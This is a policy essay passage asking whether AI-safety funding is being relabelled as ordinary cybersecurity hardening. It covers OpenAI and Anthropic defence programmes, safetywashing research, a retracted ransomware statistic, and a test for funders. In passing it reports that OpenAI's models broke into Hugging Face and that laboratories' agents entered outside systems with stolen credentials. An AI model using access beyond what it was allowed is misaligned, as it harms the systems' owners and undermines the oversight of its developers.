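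OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). It also covers training and technical support. But a water company can't use the credit to buy a new firewall, and if its main weakness is a firewall the maker stopped supporting years ago, a better tool for finding flaws doesn't help much.

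There is some evidence that the programme is useful. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in help after attacks on American water systems, and Help Net Security reports that the teams fixed flaws while the systems kept running. Errol Weiss, security chief of an organisation that helps hospitals share threat information, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential protection to the hospitals that need it most. There is also no sign that OpenAI took the billion from research on controlling its agents.

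Anthropic's programme has a similar mix of credit and cash. Its *Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credit for using its model and $4 million in donations, so cash makes up less than 4% of the listed total. The cash went to organisations that a funder concerned with AI risk might well choose too. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two projects that help secure free software, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credit to a separate grant programme. Its *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* names Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software packages, among the first recipients.

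The choice is clearer at the OpenAI Foundation, where cyber-defence and AI safety research share a programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The work covers cyber-defence, protection against engineered pandemics, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Much of the cyber-defence money is meant for organisations that can't afford good security. If the total is fixed, spending on a hospital's defences leaves less for research on keeping AI models under control.

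Zaremba answers that AI companies already spend a lot on model safety, while poorer organisations will struggle to defend themselves. He may well be right, but he doesn't compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each area. He also says the foundation is preparing for new security problems that human-level AI would create. There is a much stronger case for spending AI safety money on that work than on a hospital's overdue updates.

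Sometimes security work is labelled AI safety without the work itself changing. An effective altruism website lists the *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a $1 million scheme, under both "AI safety & policy" and "Information security". The grants can pay, for example, for using AI to install software updates more efficiently. Anyone who used the listing to add up AI safety spending would include any such grants.

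### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after a related mistake, that of presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. To test for it, the researchers scored 26 chat models for general ability, based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked whether the models with high scores also did well on tests that people use to measure safety.

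Scores on AI safety benchmarks often rose with models' general ability. Scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability, and scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. For comparison, the correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams is 81.5%. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score just by building a more capable model, then advertise the result as safer AI.

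Hardening isn't a general improvement in AI, but the same trick works with it. The number of secure routers goes up whenever anyone spends more on router security, whatever their reason. A foundation that replaces 100,000 routers and reports this as AI safety progress has counted crime prevention under another name. Ren and colleagues want people who publish safety tests to report how closely the results follow general ability. A foundation could do something similar by estimating how many of those routers their owners would have replaced anyway, and how much the rest reduced AI risk. (A high correlation doesn't make a test worthless, and good crime prevention is still good under the wrong name.)

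Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, are more suspicious of the companies. They argue that practices such as red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, have made safety claims acceptable without being able to guarantee safety. In their view, these practices partly serve to support commercial development. This might apply to OpenAI, which announced its billion less than two months after its models broke into Hugging Face. Protecting water companies doesn't make OpenAI's agents easier to control, so it would be safetywashing to count the announcement as progress in controlling them. In fairness, the company filed the announcement under "Security".

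### Security budgets spent on dramatic scenarios

The opposite distortion can also happen, when a company worried about AI attacks buys protection against them before fixing its old firewall. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

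The paper attracted attention and then heavy criticism. Beaumont called its findings almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he laughed even harder when he read the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT removed the paper from its website and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

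A manager who believed the 80% figure would have had good reason to buy defences against AI first and replace the VPN appliance later. Nobody seems to have shown how many managers did so. Beaumont's claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" also needs updating, since AI agents carried out serious attacks in 2026. But the agent that attacked the European telecoms provider got in through a flaw the maker had already fixed, so the manager would still have done better to install updates first.

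The alarm over Claude Mythos in 2026 was better founded, but it may have had a similar effect on spending. OODA Loop's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investments, Widening ‘Valley of Death’* reports that AI has greatly increased investment in cybersecurity this year, while making it harder for customers to judge what they need. ISACA's *Claude Mythos Is Redefining the Cyberthreat Landscape* points out that the underlying kinds of flaw have not changed and basic precautions still matter. A talk at a 2026 SANS conference was billed as describing the "surprisingly low-tech reality" of current ransomware groups.

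Vague names make this kind of distortion harder to notice. In February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "safety" usually means preventing harm of any kind, while "security" implies an attacker, and warns that the new name could narrow the institute's work. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts said a narrow definition might leave out problems such as biased decisions.

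"AI security" has also changed meaning. The founder of an Australian security company writes in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* that the term used to mean protecting AI models from people who try to manipulate them, but that people now often use it for something else. An official approving an "AI security" budget should ask whether it would pay to protect a model from manipulation or a hospital from criminals who use AI.

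### Whether alarm about AI crowds out other concerns

These examples show that AI money has gone to ordinary security and that bad figures about AI attacks are circulating, but they don't establish that anything else lost out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts from AI's present harms. It breaks the complaint into steps and examines whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. For instance, investment in AI grew along with talk of extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both.

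Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

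The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

The main reason for doubt is the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some apparent effects were bound to turn up by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard of significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small distraction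 effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The result is reassuring about people's opinions, but it doesn't transfer easily to hardening. The immediate harms in the experiments didn't include old firewalls, and participants could worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, whereas money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

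### Urgency without relabelling

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have long spent far too little on dangers such as pandemics. If fear of people using AI to exploit old weaknesses made governments act faster, they say, that "would be a good outcome". But they think it would be "highly counterproductive" to reframe existing risks as AI risks and prioritize AI-specific remedies.

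Their example is bioterrorism. Terrorists may find language models useful, but they also find the internet useful, and people don't call bioterrorism an internet risk. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether a terrorist learned the method from a chatbot or a library. If officials think of bioterrorism as an AI risk, they are more likely to restrict chatbots and neglect these controls. Email filters and browser warnings similarly work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

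Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against restricting models instead of fixing old weaknesses, but weaker against calling a router rule AI safety. That label reframes an existing risk, but the remedy is still an ordinary one that also works against human criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor even expect hardening critical infrastructure to give some protection against AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Their argument does give a reason to watch for cases where the label changes the remedy. A water company that needs a new firewall but gets credit to use an AI model is closer to the problem they describe, although they also want defenders to adopt AI.

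The best reply to them is that there isn't time to be careful about names. On 27 August 2026 more than 100 technology and security companies published an open letter warning of a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put critical services at severe risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Anthropic called Glasswing "an urgent attempt" to use its model's abilities for defence. If a hospital could get AI money this month but would have to wait two years for a government grant, insisting on the right budget could leave patients exposed in the meantime.

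Many of these companies sell security products, so they benefit from a sense of urgency, but they may still be right. The argument is most convincing for measures that take effect quickly, such as cancelling leaked passwords, and much less convincing for a rule on new products that will take years to reach most homes. The argument also limits how much credit an AI funder can claim. If the hospital would have replaced its firewalls in two years anyway, and the new ones last five, the funder has added two years of protection. Comparing a measure with a few alternatives takes days, so even a funder in a hurry usually has time to do it.

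### A two-part test for funders and officials

A funder or official can guard against these distortions by asking whether they would still choose a measure if nobody called it AI safety, and whether they would choose it from a list drawn up for AI risk alone. Whoever draws up the list should start from the ways an agent could do harm. Ideally they shouldn't know which measure is under consideration, because people are good at finding reasons to include what they already want to buy.

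Login security passes both parts. Suppose a government considers paying for security keys, small devices that employees plug in to prove who they are. For a company with 100 employees, the keys and the help that people need with them cost $1,500 a year. The company has a 3% yearly chance of a $500,000 ransomware loss, which is an expected loss of $15,000. If a third of such attacks start with a stolen password and the keys stop 80% of those, they prevent $4,000 of expected loss a year. Even if criminals carry out half of the prevented attacks elsewhere, society saves $2,000, so the government would still choose the keys without the label. (These figures are invented. With the same assumptions, the keys stop paying for themselves if the chance of an attack is below 2.25%.)

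A list of what to harden against AI risk would probably include logins even if it ignored crime, because in 2026 the laboratories' agents got into outside systems with stolen credentials, exposed login details and weak passwords. But the list would put different logins first. Lewis makes a similar point about animal charities. Even if they were the best way to improve the far future, the charity that improved it most probably wouldn't be the one that does most for animals today. The government would start with employees who connect through a VPN if it wanted to prevent crime, but with accounts that control AI chips or publish software packages if it wanted to reduce AI risk. To reduce AI risk, it would also protect the passwords that programs use to log in to each other, since a program can't plug in a security key. AI safety money could fairly pay for those additions.

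Replacing unsupported home routers passes only the first part. The internet provider in the earlier example would still replace them without the label, because the new routers prevent more damage from crime than they cost. But someone spending the same money to reduce AI risk would start with AI laboratories, accounts with AI chips, logins and package registries, and would probably run out of money before reaching routers.

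A funder who shares Amodei's fear of a giant botnet could reasonably give routers a higher priority. But that fear is a stronger reason to prioritize TV boxes, which made up most of the devices in several of the largest recent botnets. If the funder still wants to start with routers, it's probably not because of AI risk.
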